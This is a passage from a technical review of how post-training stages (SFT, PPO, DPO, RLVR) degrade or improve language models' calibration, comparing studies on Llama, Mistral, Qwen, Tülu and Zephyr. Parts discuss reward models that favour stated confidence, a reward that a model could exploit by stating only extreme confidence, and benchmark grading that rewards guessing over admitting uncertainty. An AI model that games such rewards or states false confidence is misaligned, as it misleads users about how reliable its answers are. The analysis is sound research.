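averaged over many pairs. It teaches the reward model to favour high confidence after a chosen reply and low confidence after a rejected one, and it requires no new human labels.

PPO-C keeps the old reward model and adjusts its scores during PPO. It removes the stated confidence from the reply, scores what is left, and compares that score $\hat{r}$ with a running average Δ of recent scores:

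$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1 and a reply scores 2, a stated confidence of 0.9 raises the reward to 2.8 and a confidence of 0.1 lowers it to 1.2. For a reply that scores 0, the same two confidences give rewards of −0.8 and 0.8.

The comparison covered Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six datasets. The results below are for four professional subjects from MMLU, the closest match to OpenAI's test, and the models answered directly without reasoning first.

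| Training | Llama 3 8B: ECE | Accuracy | Mistral 7B: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.431 | 48.0% | 0.413 | 50.3% |
| PPO | 0.408 | 50.5% | 0.430 | 49.9% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.495 | 50.1% | 0.457 | 48.7% |
| PPO-M | 0.385 | 50.2% | 0.372 | 50.2% |
| PPO-C | 0.332 | 48.0% | 0.369 | 50.5% |

Ordinary PPO harmed calibration less than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers write that calibration was worse after PPO than after SFT, but for Llama, PPO lowered ECE in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and prompt. For Mistral with direct answers, it raised ECE on five of the six datasets, though never by more than 0.02.

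The row for PPO with confidence prompts is better evidence of a biased reward. This version used the uncorrected reward model, and a quarter of its single-turn training prompts included a request for a confidence score. Its ECE was higher than that of ordinary PPO by 0.087 for Llama and 0.027 for Mistral. Ordinary PPO training included no such requests, so the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores had little chance to affect it.

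Both remedies lowered ECE with little change in accuracy. The best case was Llama on CommonsenseQA, where ECE was 0.173 with ordinary PPO and 0.046 with PPO-C, while accuracy rose from 76.4 to 77.0 percent. On MMLU, though, both models remained badly overconfident. On school arithmetic problems, which the models got right only about one time in ten without reasoning, ECE stayed near 0.8 regardless of the training method.

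PPO-C's adjustment is linear in *s*, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. If a reply has a 70 percent chance of scoring 1 above the average and a 30 percent chance of scoring 1 below it, the expected adjustment is 0.8(*s* − 0.5), which is greatest when the model states complete confidence. A model that fully exploited this reward would state only the lowest or highest confidence. The lower ECEs suggest that the trained models didn't fully exploit it.

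All these results concern stated confidence, which the GPT-4 plots didn't measure. No answer letter sounds more confident than another, so when a model replies with a single letter, a reward for confident wording doesn't directly train the model to put more probability on any of them. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* therefore can't explain the right-hand plot, even though it is about the same kind of training.

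Other faults in a reward model could still distort letter probabilities. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases to patterns in reward models' training data, and tests them with altered replies, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. The KL formula would also apply if a reward model favoured one answer for any reason unrelated to accuracy. But nobody has shown that OpenAI's reward models had such a bias between answer letters.

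### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the false confidence that survives post-training to the way developers test their models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing a stranger's birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

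A model that admits uncertainty will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" below a reply with invented facts.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The expected score for answering is then

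$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a model that is 60 percent sure:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score for answering | Score for "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 | Abstain |

(The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

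This argument holds only if benchmarks influence how models are trained. Developers may choose training methods that raise benchmark scores, or they may use the same grading as a reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses right-or-wrong rewards, which don't penalise guessing and often make calibration worse. It proposes a reward that also scores the model's stated confidence.

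The argument is convincing for open questions, but it doesn't easily explain results on a test where the model has to choose an option. MMLU has no option for "I don't know", and OpenAI recorded the probabilities of all four letters whether or not the model would have abstained if it could. A model that picks B on a set of questions and is right only 40 percent of the time can still be perfectly calibrated, as long as it gives B a probability of 0.4 each time.

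An incentive to guess could still affect the plot by moving probability from "I don't know" to the answer letters. But that would only remove uncertainty about the format, as solved examples did for the Llama base models. If the model's beliefs were calibrated, this would correct its underconfidence without making it overconfident.

Right-or-wrong grading can explain the plot through sharpening, since it rewards always choosing the likeliest letter. That incentive would be just as strong if "I don't know" had never been a possible reply. Deducting points for mistakes wouldn't remove it either, because with four options and no way to abstain, a penalty lowers the expected score of every letter but leaves the likeliest one ahead.

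### What OpenAI's disclosures can distinguish

Guessing instead of abstaining is an unlikely cause of the overconfidence, given the format of OpenAI's test, and the plots contain no evidence for or against a reward for confident wording. Other possible causes are that PPO sharpened calibrated probabilities, that SFT made the probabilities too extreme before PPO started, or that the reward model favoured wrong answers on some questions. Each can put too much probability on the chosen letter, so they could all produce much the same curve.

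Because OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, outsiders don't know the value of β, the size of the rewards or how long PPO ran. OpenAI did say it did no specific training for the exams in its report. This makes it less likely that training on those exams caused GPT-4's overconfidence, but it doesn't cover MMLU or multiple-choice questions in general.

The letter probabilities for individual questions would be much more informative than the binned averages. If post-training had only lowered the temperature, plotting the log-odds between any two letters after training against their log-odds before would give a straight line through the origin. A right-or-wrong reward on questions the model couldn't tell apart would bend the line, because the difference in average reward between two letters can't exceed 1, however sure the model was. A reward model that scored particular answers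 wrongly would scatter the points and sometimes change which letter was most likely. OpenAI had the models needed for this comparison but published nothing like it.

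## Apple's test across model families

The Llama experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions and tested only a few 7B models stage by stage. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple published more than 650 tests of free-text answers from several developers' models. They also proposed a theory that gives a reason to expect calibration after pretraining or SFT, but none after reinforcement learning or DPO. That seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning degraded calibration and PPO degraded it only slightly more.

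### Fifty replies to each question

To measure semantic confidence, Nakkiran and colleagues prompted each model with five solved examples for each question and sampled 50 replies at temperature 1. A simple program extracted the short standard answer from one-word replies and worked solutions with a marked final answer. A chat model, Qwen3-14B, extracted it from full-sentence replies.

In mathematics, two replies counted as the same if their standard answers matched exactly. For trivia, Qwen3-14B also judged whether two answers agreed, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" would go in one group. The answer shared by the largest group counted as the model's answer, and that group's share of the 50 replies was the confidence. An earlier paper, *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, defines confidence the same way.

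When grouping answers, the judge makes the confidence too low if it separates two wordings of the same answer, and too high if it merges different answers. Sampling also biases the confidence upward, as it did in *Just Ask for Calibration*, but the bias is smaller with 50 samples than with ten. A model evenly split between two answers looks about 56 percent confident with 50 samples, compared with 62 percent with ten.

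The researchers did this for up to 10,000 questions per dataset and compared confidence with accuracy using SmoothECE, a version of ECE that averages over neighbouring confidence values instead of sorting them into bins. They set the averaging width to 0.05, which makes the results roughly comparable to ordinary ECE with bins of that width.

### The local-loss argument

The model in the earlier example is right only 60 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. If we treat all the other answers as one alternative, lowering its confidence to 60 percent would reduce its average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673.

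Nakkiran and colleagues consider all adjustments of this kind, in which the model raises or lowers the probability of its commonest answer by an amount that depends only on its confidence. They call a model locally loss-optimal if none of these adjustments would reduce its loss, and they prove that this is equivalent to perfect calibration. (Kalai and colleagues' argument about δ is similar but uses only one adjustment.)

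They also prove an approximate version for imperfect models. With log loss, a model with a calibration error of ε could reduce its loss by at least 2ε². That is at least 0.02 for an error of 0.1, but possibly only 0.0002 for an error of 0.01. Pretraining should therefore be much better at removing large calibration errors than small ones.

The adjustment is harder to make than it sounds, because a language model writes one token at a time. To lower its confidence in an answer such as Paris from 70 to 60 percent, the model has to multiply the probability of every reply that means Paris by about 0.64 and then rescale. It can do so only by changing the probability of each next token, and the right change depends on where that token is likely to lead. Before rescaling, the factor for a token is

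$$1 - 0.36\,g$$

where *g* is the probability that the reply will mean Paris if it continues with that token. If a reply that opens with "Paris" always means Paris, the factor for that opening is 0.64. If one that opens with "Rome" never does, its factor is 1. The opening "The" could lead to either answer, and if it leads to Paris 70 percent of the time, its factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" is 14 percent less likely as an opening, "Rome" is a third more likely, and "The" is as likely as before.

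To get these factors right, the model must be able to predict its own answer from the start. The prediction can be correct even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model may give the wrong city as a country's capital and still correctly estimate that seven in ten of its replies would name that city.

The full argument has three steps, and only one of them has a complete proof.

| Claim | Support |
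|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its loss | Proved |
| A base model has already made every such adjustment that is easy to learn | Assumed, with a weaker theorem about networks that reach the lowest possible loss |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Proved only that a small circuit could make the adjustment, which doesn't guarantee that training would find it |

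The assumption that the model is locally loss-optimal is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor of text. But it has to hold on each set of test questions separately, because a model could be locally loss-optimal over the whole web and still be overconfident about trivia. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data is large and varied enough to cover the kinds of questions they used. They would expect TruthfulQA to be an exception because it consists of common misconceptions.

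The Apple researchers also tested whether models are better calibrated when their answers can be predicted in advance. For five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 14B, they trained small LoRA add-ons to immediately give the short answer the original model would eventually reach, whether or not it was correct. They tested each model on school arithmetic with three styles of reply, for 15 cases in total. The models were well calibrated in the cases where the add-on predicted their answers well. Both prediction and calibration were poor when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

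This result is encouraging for the theory, but it comes from one model family and one dataset. Most of the badly calibrated cases also involved reasoning, so something else about reasoning could have caused both the poor predictions and the poor calibration.

### Base models and instruct models

The main experiments covered the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, Google's Gemma models and Microsoft's phi-4, with sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. (The paper's text has "Gemini", but its list of models contains Gemma.) The experiments used four datasets: GSM8K, made up of school word problems; OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics; TriviaQA; and SimpleQA, factual questions that its developers chose because they were hard for OpenAI's models. The models answered with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

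Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered briefly or in a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. The instruct models, which developers had post-trained to follow instructions, were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. The SmoothECE values for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the difference could be.

| Model | Base, brief | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Instruct, brief | Instruct, sentence | Instruct, reasoning |
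|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The instruct models' errors on brief answers are suspiciously high. An overconfident model's error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, so an error of 0.951 means Qwen3-14B was almost certain of its answers and right at most about 5 percent of the time. Some of this could be an artefact, because Qwen models sometimes reasoned step by step even when asked for a single word. Nakkiran and colleagues discarded long replies to remove those cases, and the remaining replies may have been unusual. The sentence column is probably a better guide, and the error there, about 0.5, is still very large.

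The more accurate base models were not better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, among others, had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The results may differ because small models have trouble connecting an option with its letter, which doesn't matter when they write out the answer.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) also found the contrast between base and instruct models in two of the same families, using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The contrast therefore does not depend on semantic confidence.

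| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruct | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the instruct models must have become far more confident. If all the calibration error is overconfidence, the instruct version of Gemma-3-27B was about 96 percent confident on average but right less than half the time.

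None of these comparisons shows which stage of post-training degraded calibration, because instruct models usually go through several. In their November 2025 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the degradation to "RL instruction-tuning". They changed this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, which fits their evidence better.

### Step-by-step reasoning

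Base models became underconfident on both mathematical datasets when they reasoned before answering. Instruct models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. This miscalibration is consistent with the theory, since a model usually can't predict the answer to a hard problem before working it out.

The underconfidence comes partly from the way the experiment defines accuracy. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 go wrong in various ways. The model's confidence is 0.6, but the experiment counts the problem as correct because the most common answer is right. If most problems follow this pattern, the model's accuracy is close to 100 percent and it looks underconfident by 40 points. But 60 percent is the correct figure for a user who sees only one reply, because a single attempt succeeds 60 percent of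 the time.

A result for short answers therefore may not hold for models trained to reason. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), Li, Du and colleagues compared confidence before and after a chain of thought and found that the training stage may also matter in a different way.

### Mistral 7B before and after DPO

Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages for one model, Mistral-7B-v0.1. They compared the base model with two public versions from the Zephyr project, one after SFT and the other after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the SFT version and the base model were both better calibrated. They show the three calibration errors in bar charts but don't give the numbers in their discussion. Their list of models also includes SFT and DPO versions of the larger Mixtral model, but they don't compare these in the discussion.

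The training recipe helps explain the result. According to *Zephyr* (2023), the project's final model was trained with one epoch of SFT on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that ChatGPT wrote, and three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored replies from several models. After one epoch of DPO, the model had already overfitted badly and ranked every training pair correctly. The public versions in Apple's test come from the same project but may have been trained for a different number of epochs.

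Even after the model ranks every pair correctly, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected replies widens. The model can therefore keep becoming more confident without learning anything new about which answers are right. SFT has a similar weakness if it repeats the same examples too often, but this is less of a risk with one epoch.

Other researchers using different tests have found overconfidence after DPO. *CATTO* (2026) compares reliability diagrams for SFT and DPO models and finds strong overconfidence in the DPO models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes the problem to preference collapse, which it argues carries over to multiple-choice questions.

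### Why Zhu and colleagues found the opposite

In the Mistral comparison, SFT harmed calibration only a little, while preference training harmed it a lot. Zhu and colleagues had found the reverse with LLaMA-7B. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, but some of these differences explain the opposite results much better than others.

#### The measure and the prompt

Zhu and colleagues used the probability of a single token, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues used the meaning of whole replies. This difference probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because the letter probabilities that He and colleagues reported for Zephyr also pointed to DPO, not SFT, as the harmful stage. That evidence depends on their main text naming the right model.

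The prompt alone can have a large effect on calibration. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023), adding one solved example to the prompt lowered the ECE of the Mistral-7B-v0.1 base model from 0.193 to 0.059 on one task but raised it from 0.054 to 0.121 on another. Zhu and colleagues and Nakkiran and colleagues both used five examples, so the number of examples can't explain any disagreement between their results.

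Nakkiran and colleagues used a chat template, the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation, only for post-trained models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* estimates the effect of a chat template from six pairs of base and instruct models. Instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and adding the template raised it by another 2.7. The template could account for a small part of the gap between a base model and its instruct version. It can't easily explain the gap between Zephyr's SFT and DPO versions, because both had the template.

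#### The model

LLaMA-7B and Mistral 7B are similar in size, but Mistral is more accurate. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in accuracy distort comparisons of ECE between models, and that correcting for them often reverses the rankings. This is a good reason not to compare the size of the errors between the two studies. Comparing the order of stages within a study is less of a problem as long as accuracy stays about the same from stage to stage, as it generally did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

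Calibration after post-training can also differ widely between developers' models. In Xie and colleagues' tests on CommonsenseQA, Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 78.7 percent and an ECE of 0.200, while Zhipu AI's GLM-4-9B had an accuracy of 81.8 percent and an ECE of 0.025. Both were presumably chat versions. Their accuracies are too close to explain the eightfold difference in ECE, which must come from something else about the models or their training.

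#### The data and the length of training

Differences in the amount and kind of SFT are a more promising explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration suffered most after several epochs on the repetitive Alpaca data, while a single epoch on OpenAssistant improved calibration on MMLU. Zephyr's recipe included only one epoch of SFT, so the two results conflict less than they first seem to.

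The local-loss argument is compatible with both. It requires a low loss on new text, and training on log loss doesn't ensure this if the model starts to memorise its examples. Guo and colleagues' image classifiers had this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that people who train classifiers often continue after the loss on new images starts to rise, because they care about accuracy, whereas developers of language models usually stop earlier. Training for several epochs on Alpaca may be more like training an image classifier than like pretraining.

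The fine-tuning text also has to resemble the test questions. Even a perfect fit to chat dialogues doesn't guarantee calibration on professional law questions, and He and colleagues had made a model overconfident on MMLU by training it to spot duplicate questions. Although SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, the theory implies only that SFT can preserve calibration if it is brief, varied and close enough to the questions of interest.

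#### The preference stage

The preference training also differed. Zhu and colleagues ran PPO gently, with LoRA and a low learning rate, on a model that SFT had already made badly calibrated. Zephyr's SFT model was still well calibrated, so DPO had more room to make calibration worse, and the Zephyr recipe ran DPO until the model overfit.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence that PPO is not inherently gentler than DPO. It measures a model's branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible tokens the model chooses between at each step. In a controlled comparison, the branching factor was 2.35 after SFT, and further training reduced it by almost the same amount with DPO (to 2.17) and PPO (to 2.19). A lower branching factor doesn't necessarily mean overconfidence, since a model that has learned more should also have fewer plausible continuations.

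The same work used a story-writing task to follow OLMo-2, a family of open models with public checkpoints from each training stage. Whether SFT or DPO narrowed the output more depended on the training recipe and the size of the model. If calibration behaves similarly, the stage that degrades it may also vary between models, so Zhu and colleagues and Nakkiran and colleagues could both be right about the models they tested.

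## Tests by training stage and on reasoning models

Some developers of open models publish the intermediate versions that OpenAI kept private. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 used these versions to measure confidence after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, sometimes in the same family of models. They also tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Most of the results agree with the GPT-4 plots, but one reasoning model was better calibrated than its base model.

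### Confident errors from the base model to RLVR

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed two families of open models. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 8B and goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Zephyr starts from Mistral 7B and goes through SFT and DPO, the stages Apple had compared. Each version answered 22,267 short factual questions, 9,758 from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, a set built from Wikidata entries, many of them about obscure people and works.

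The models wrote their answers with greedy decoding, and a program checked whether each answer contained an accepted name. Confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$\bar{p} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}$$

A confident error is a wrong answer for which this mean is at least 0.95. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 1 and 1 has a mean of 0.965, so it counts as confident. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors from other models in the study and agreed that 493 were factually false, so faulty marking isn't a serious worry.

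| Model | Stage | Confident errors | Confident right answers, share of all questions | Wrong share of confident answers | Tokens per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Tülu 3 | SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8% | 3.3 |
| Tülu 3 | DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% | 3.5 |
| Tülu 3 | RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 13% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 186 | 13.0% | 6% | 3.2 |
| Zephyr | SFT | 13 | 0.4% | 14% | 12.5 |
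| Zephyr | DPO | 655 | 15.0% | 17% | 40.9 |

The final version of Tülu 3 made 852 confident errors, compared with 63 for its base model. Huang and colleagues report a 13.7-fold increase, which comes from dividing rounded percentages, but the increase calculated from the counts is 13.5-fold.

Most of that increase comes from the model being confident much more often. Confident answers, whether right or wrong, rose from about 7 to 28 percent of the total, a factor of 4.2. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by a factor of 3.2, and the two factors multiply to 13.5. This share is the better guide to calibration, because a model that has learned more should be confident more often. Its increase is still large, and it rose at every stage.

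#### Could accuracy or answer length explain it?

A fall in accuracy can't explain a 13-fold increase. The Llama 3.1 base model was 55.3 percent accurate in Huang and colleagues' main results, so even if the final Tülu model had got every question wrong, it would have made only 2.2 times as many errors as the base model.

Differences in accuracy could still account for a small part of the change, but the study's accuracy figures are inconsistent. In the main results, Meta's own instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B is less accurate than the base model, at 45.6 percent. In the appendix, it is more accurate on both sets of questions. The base model's count of confident errors also varies, from 23 in the appendix to 38 in the main results and 63 in the comparison by stage. The exact multiple is therefore unreliable, though all three counts are far below 852.

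Answer length matters because the confidence score averages over tokens. Usually only the first token of a name is uncertain, and the rest follow almost automatically. If the other tokens are certain, an answer of *T* tokens counts as confident when the uncertain token has a probability of at least 0.95<sup>*T*</sup>. That threshold is about 88 percent at the base model's average of 2.6 tokens and 85 percent at the final Tülu model's 3.2. This makes the test slightly easier for the final model to pass, but not by enough to explain the result.

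Answer length is a much bigger problem with Zephyr. The SFT version answered in sentences, which can be worded in many ways, and this pulled the average below 0.95 for nearly every answer, right or wrong. Its low count of 13 confident errors is therefore not evidence that it was less overconfident. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT version had 1,473 confident errors and the base model had 1,341.

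After DPO, Zephyr's wrong answers averaged 41 tokens. At that length, an answer containing a wrong name with a probability of 12 percent could count as a confident error if every other token had a probability of 100 percent. DPO may have raised the probabilities of Zephyr's phrasing as well as its factual claims, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The jump from 13 to 655 is therefore weak evidence about DPO. Apple's comparison of the same stages is more convincing because it grouped whole answers by meaning.

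Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first token, which is lower when the model is more certain how to begin. In the Tülu family, it fell from 3.6 to 2.8 after SFT, 2.2 after DPO and 1.9 after RLVR. This is useful support because Tülu's answers are so short that the first token usually begins the name. The measure is less useful for Zephyr, whose first token may just be "The".

#### The effect of the chat template

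The chat template may have added to the increase. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues ran three finished instruct models once with their chat templates and once with only "Q:" and "A:".

| Model | Base | Instruct, chat template | Instruct, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the increase in confident errors, but their counts don't support this. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85 percent for Llama. The base models' prompts also included two solved examples, while the bare prompt had none. Even without a template, the instruct models made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models.

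In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied only the amount of preference training, running DPO on Mistral 7B for up to ten epochs. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one epoch to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6 to 43.8 percent and ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.391. By the tenth epoch, confident errors had fallen to 2,137, but accuracy and ECE had worsened further. Overfitting during DPO, which also occurred in the Zephyr project, therefore seems to damage both knowledge and calibration.

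Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *BaseCal*, using OLMo 2 on TriviaQA. Every post-trained checkpoint was worse calibrated than the base model, and the final 7B instruct model had an ECE of 0.212. Their confidence score was a plain average of token probabilities, so it has the same problem with answer length, but the result at least shows that the pattern isn't limited to Tülu's training recipe.

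### Reasoning models and the case for SFT followed by RL

Not every study finds that more post-training worsens calibration. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with the models they were trained from. They grouped the reasoning models by training method: SFT on long chains of thought, RL with verifiable rewards, or SFT followed by RL.

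For the calibration test, they estimated each model's semantic confidence from ten answers to each TriviaQA question, while Apple used 50. The accuracies below come from a separate test on the same questions.

| Training | Starting model | Reasoning model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 0.114 | 0.156 | 54.5% | 34.4% |
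| SFT only | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 0.110 | 0.183 | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.112 | 0.127 | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 0.146 | 0.120 | 68.1% | 70.8% |

GLM-4-Z1-32B is a counterexample to the claim that post-training always worsens calibration. It was better calibrated than its base model by 0.026, and with nearly 18,000 questions that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But this is only one pair of models, and they differ in everything their developer did between pretraining and release.

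The improvement also matches the gain in accuracy almost exactly. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. GLM's accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points and its ECE fell by 2.6, so its average confidence probably hardly changed. Users still benefit, since the model's confidence is now closer to its accuracy. But there is no sign that RL taught the model to recognise its own uncertainty.

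DeepMath-Zero, the RL-only model, had a 20-point fall in trivia accuracy, but its ECE rose by only 4 points. By the same arithmetic, its average confidence must have fallen by about 16 points, from roughly 66 to 50 percent, if both models were overconfident throughout. ECE rose because confidence fell slightly less than accuracy. The drop in confidence is surprising because a right-or-wrong reward should sharpen the model's predictions.

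The model lost some of that accuracy because it failed to finish. Yao and colleagues found that it got stuck repeating the same flawed line of thought in 15 percent of its wrong TriviaQA answers, and that its final answer contradicted its reasoning in another 4 percent. Its developers trained it on mathematics, so TriviaQA tests it well outside its training. Of the four reasoning models, only Qwen3-14B seems to have become clearly more confident, by about 9 points.

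Yao and colleagues suggest that RL alone or SFT alone destroys information about uncertainty inside the model, but that SFT followed by RL preserves it. Their evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. But nine of the ten probe accuracies they report are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA, which seems more likely to be an error in the table than a coincidence. The 34.4 percent reported for DeepMath-Zero is also lower than a probe would score by predicting "wrong" every time. These figures therefore can't show whether training destroys or preserves information about uncertainty.

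Yao and colleagues also checked whether calibration suffered most in the models whose weights had changed most. GLM's calibration improved even though its weights had changed, on average, almost 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, so the size of the change doesn't predict the damage. They acknowledge that they compared released models without controlling the training data or the number of updates, so their grouping by pipeline is only suggestive.

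#### RL on top of reasoning SFT

A better test of the last step would compare an SFT model with the same model after only RL was added. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes two such pairs. Both start from Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, mostly long chains of thought. Other developers then trained the 14B version with RL on programming to make DeepCoder, and the 32B version with RL on mathematics to make Skywork-OR1. The results concern the confidence that the models stated after reasoning.

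| Test | Size | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL | ECE after SFT | ECE after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 14B | 46.7% | 57.7% | 0.342 | 0.222 |
| AIME | 32B | 65.7% | 51.3% | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 14B | 54.0% | 56.1% | 0.244 | 0.225 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 62.6% | 63.6% | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 14B | 5.7% | 5.3% | 0.719 | 0.705 |
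| SimpleQA | 32B | 7.3% | 6.8% | 0.702 | 0.624 |

ECE fell after RL in every row. For the 14B model, higher accuracy accounts for nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and science, as it did for GLM. The 32B model's ECE fell by 4.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, while its accuracy rose by only one point. On AIME, its ECE improved even though its accuracy fell by 14 points, which implies that its average stated confidence fell by about 20 points. Its AUROC on AIME also rose from 0.813 to 0.928, meaning its confidence scores better separated right answers from wrong ones.

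This is stronger evidence that RL can improve calibration than the GLM result is, although it also comes from a single model. It is at least partly compatible with the Tülu results, because a model can become more certain of each token it writes and still learn to write "60%" instead of "90%".

The SFT stage looks worse on factual questions. The SFT reasoning models had higher ECEs on SimpleQA than Qwen's ordinary instruct models (0.719 against 0.625 at 14B). Part of this may be a selection effect, because Zeng and colleagues counted only questions that a model attempted. Across the two factual tests, the 14B instruct model declined 1,136 questions and the reasoning model declined 102, so the reasoning model answered many questions that the instruct model had sensibly declined. The two models were also trained separately from the Qwen base model, so the SFT model is not a later version of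 the instruct model.

Other experiments show why a lower ECE after RL needs checking against accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with RLVR on questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy rose from 16.4 to 61.7 percent and ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38. The trained model still got 38 percent of answers wrong, which matches its ECE, so it must have stated almost complete confidence nearly every time. Its AUROC was 0.51, hardly better than chance. On tests outside the training data, accuracy rose by only 3 points and ECE stayed at 0.48.

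*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues on theoretical grounds that accuracy and calibration inherently conflict during training, because the updates that most improve accuracy work against those that reduce calibration error. The 32B model suggests that this conflict doesn't always worsen calibration in practice.

### Three kinds of training on the same problems

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of one kind of training, because the models differ in too many other ways. In July 2026, Li and colleagues instead trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematical problems, each with a different method. The first copy learned by SFT from the correct solutions of a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The second learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the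 smaller model writes its own solutions and is trained to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Like SFT, on-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, but on text the model wrote itself.

Li and colleagues measured confidence from the 20 most probable next tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log p_i$$

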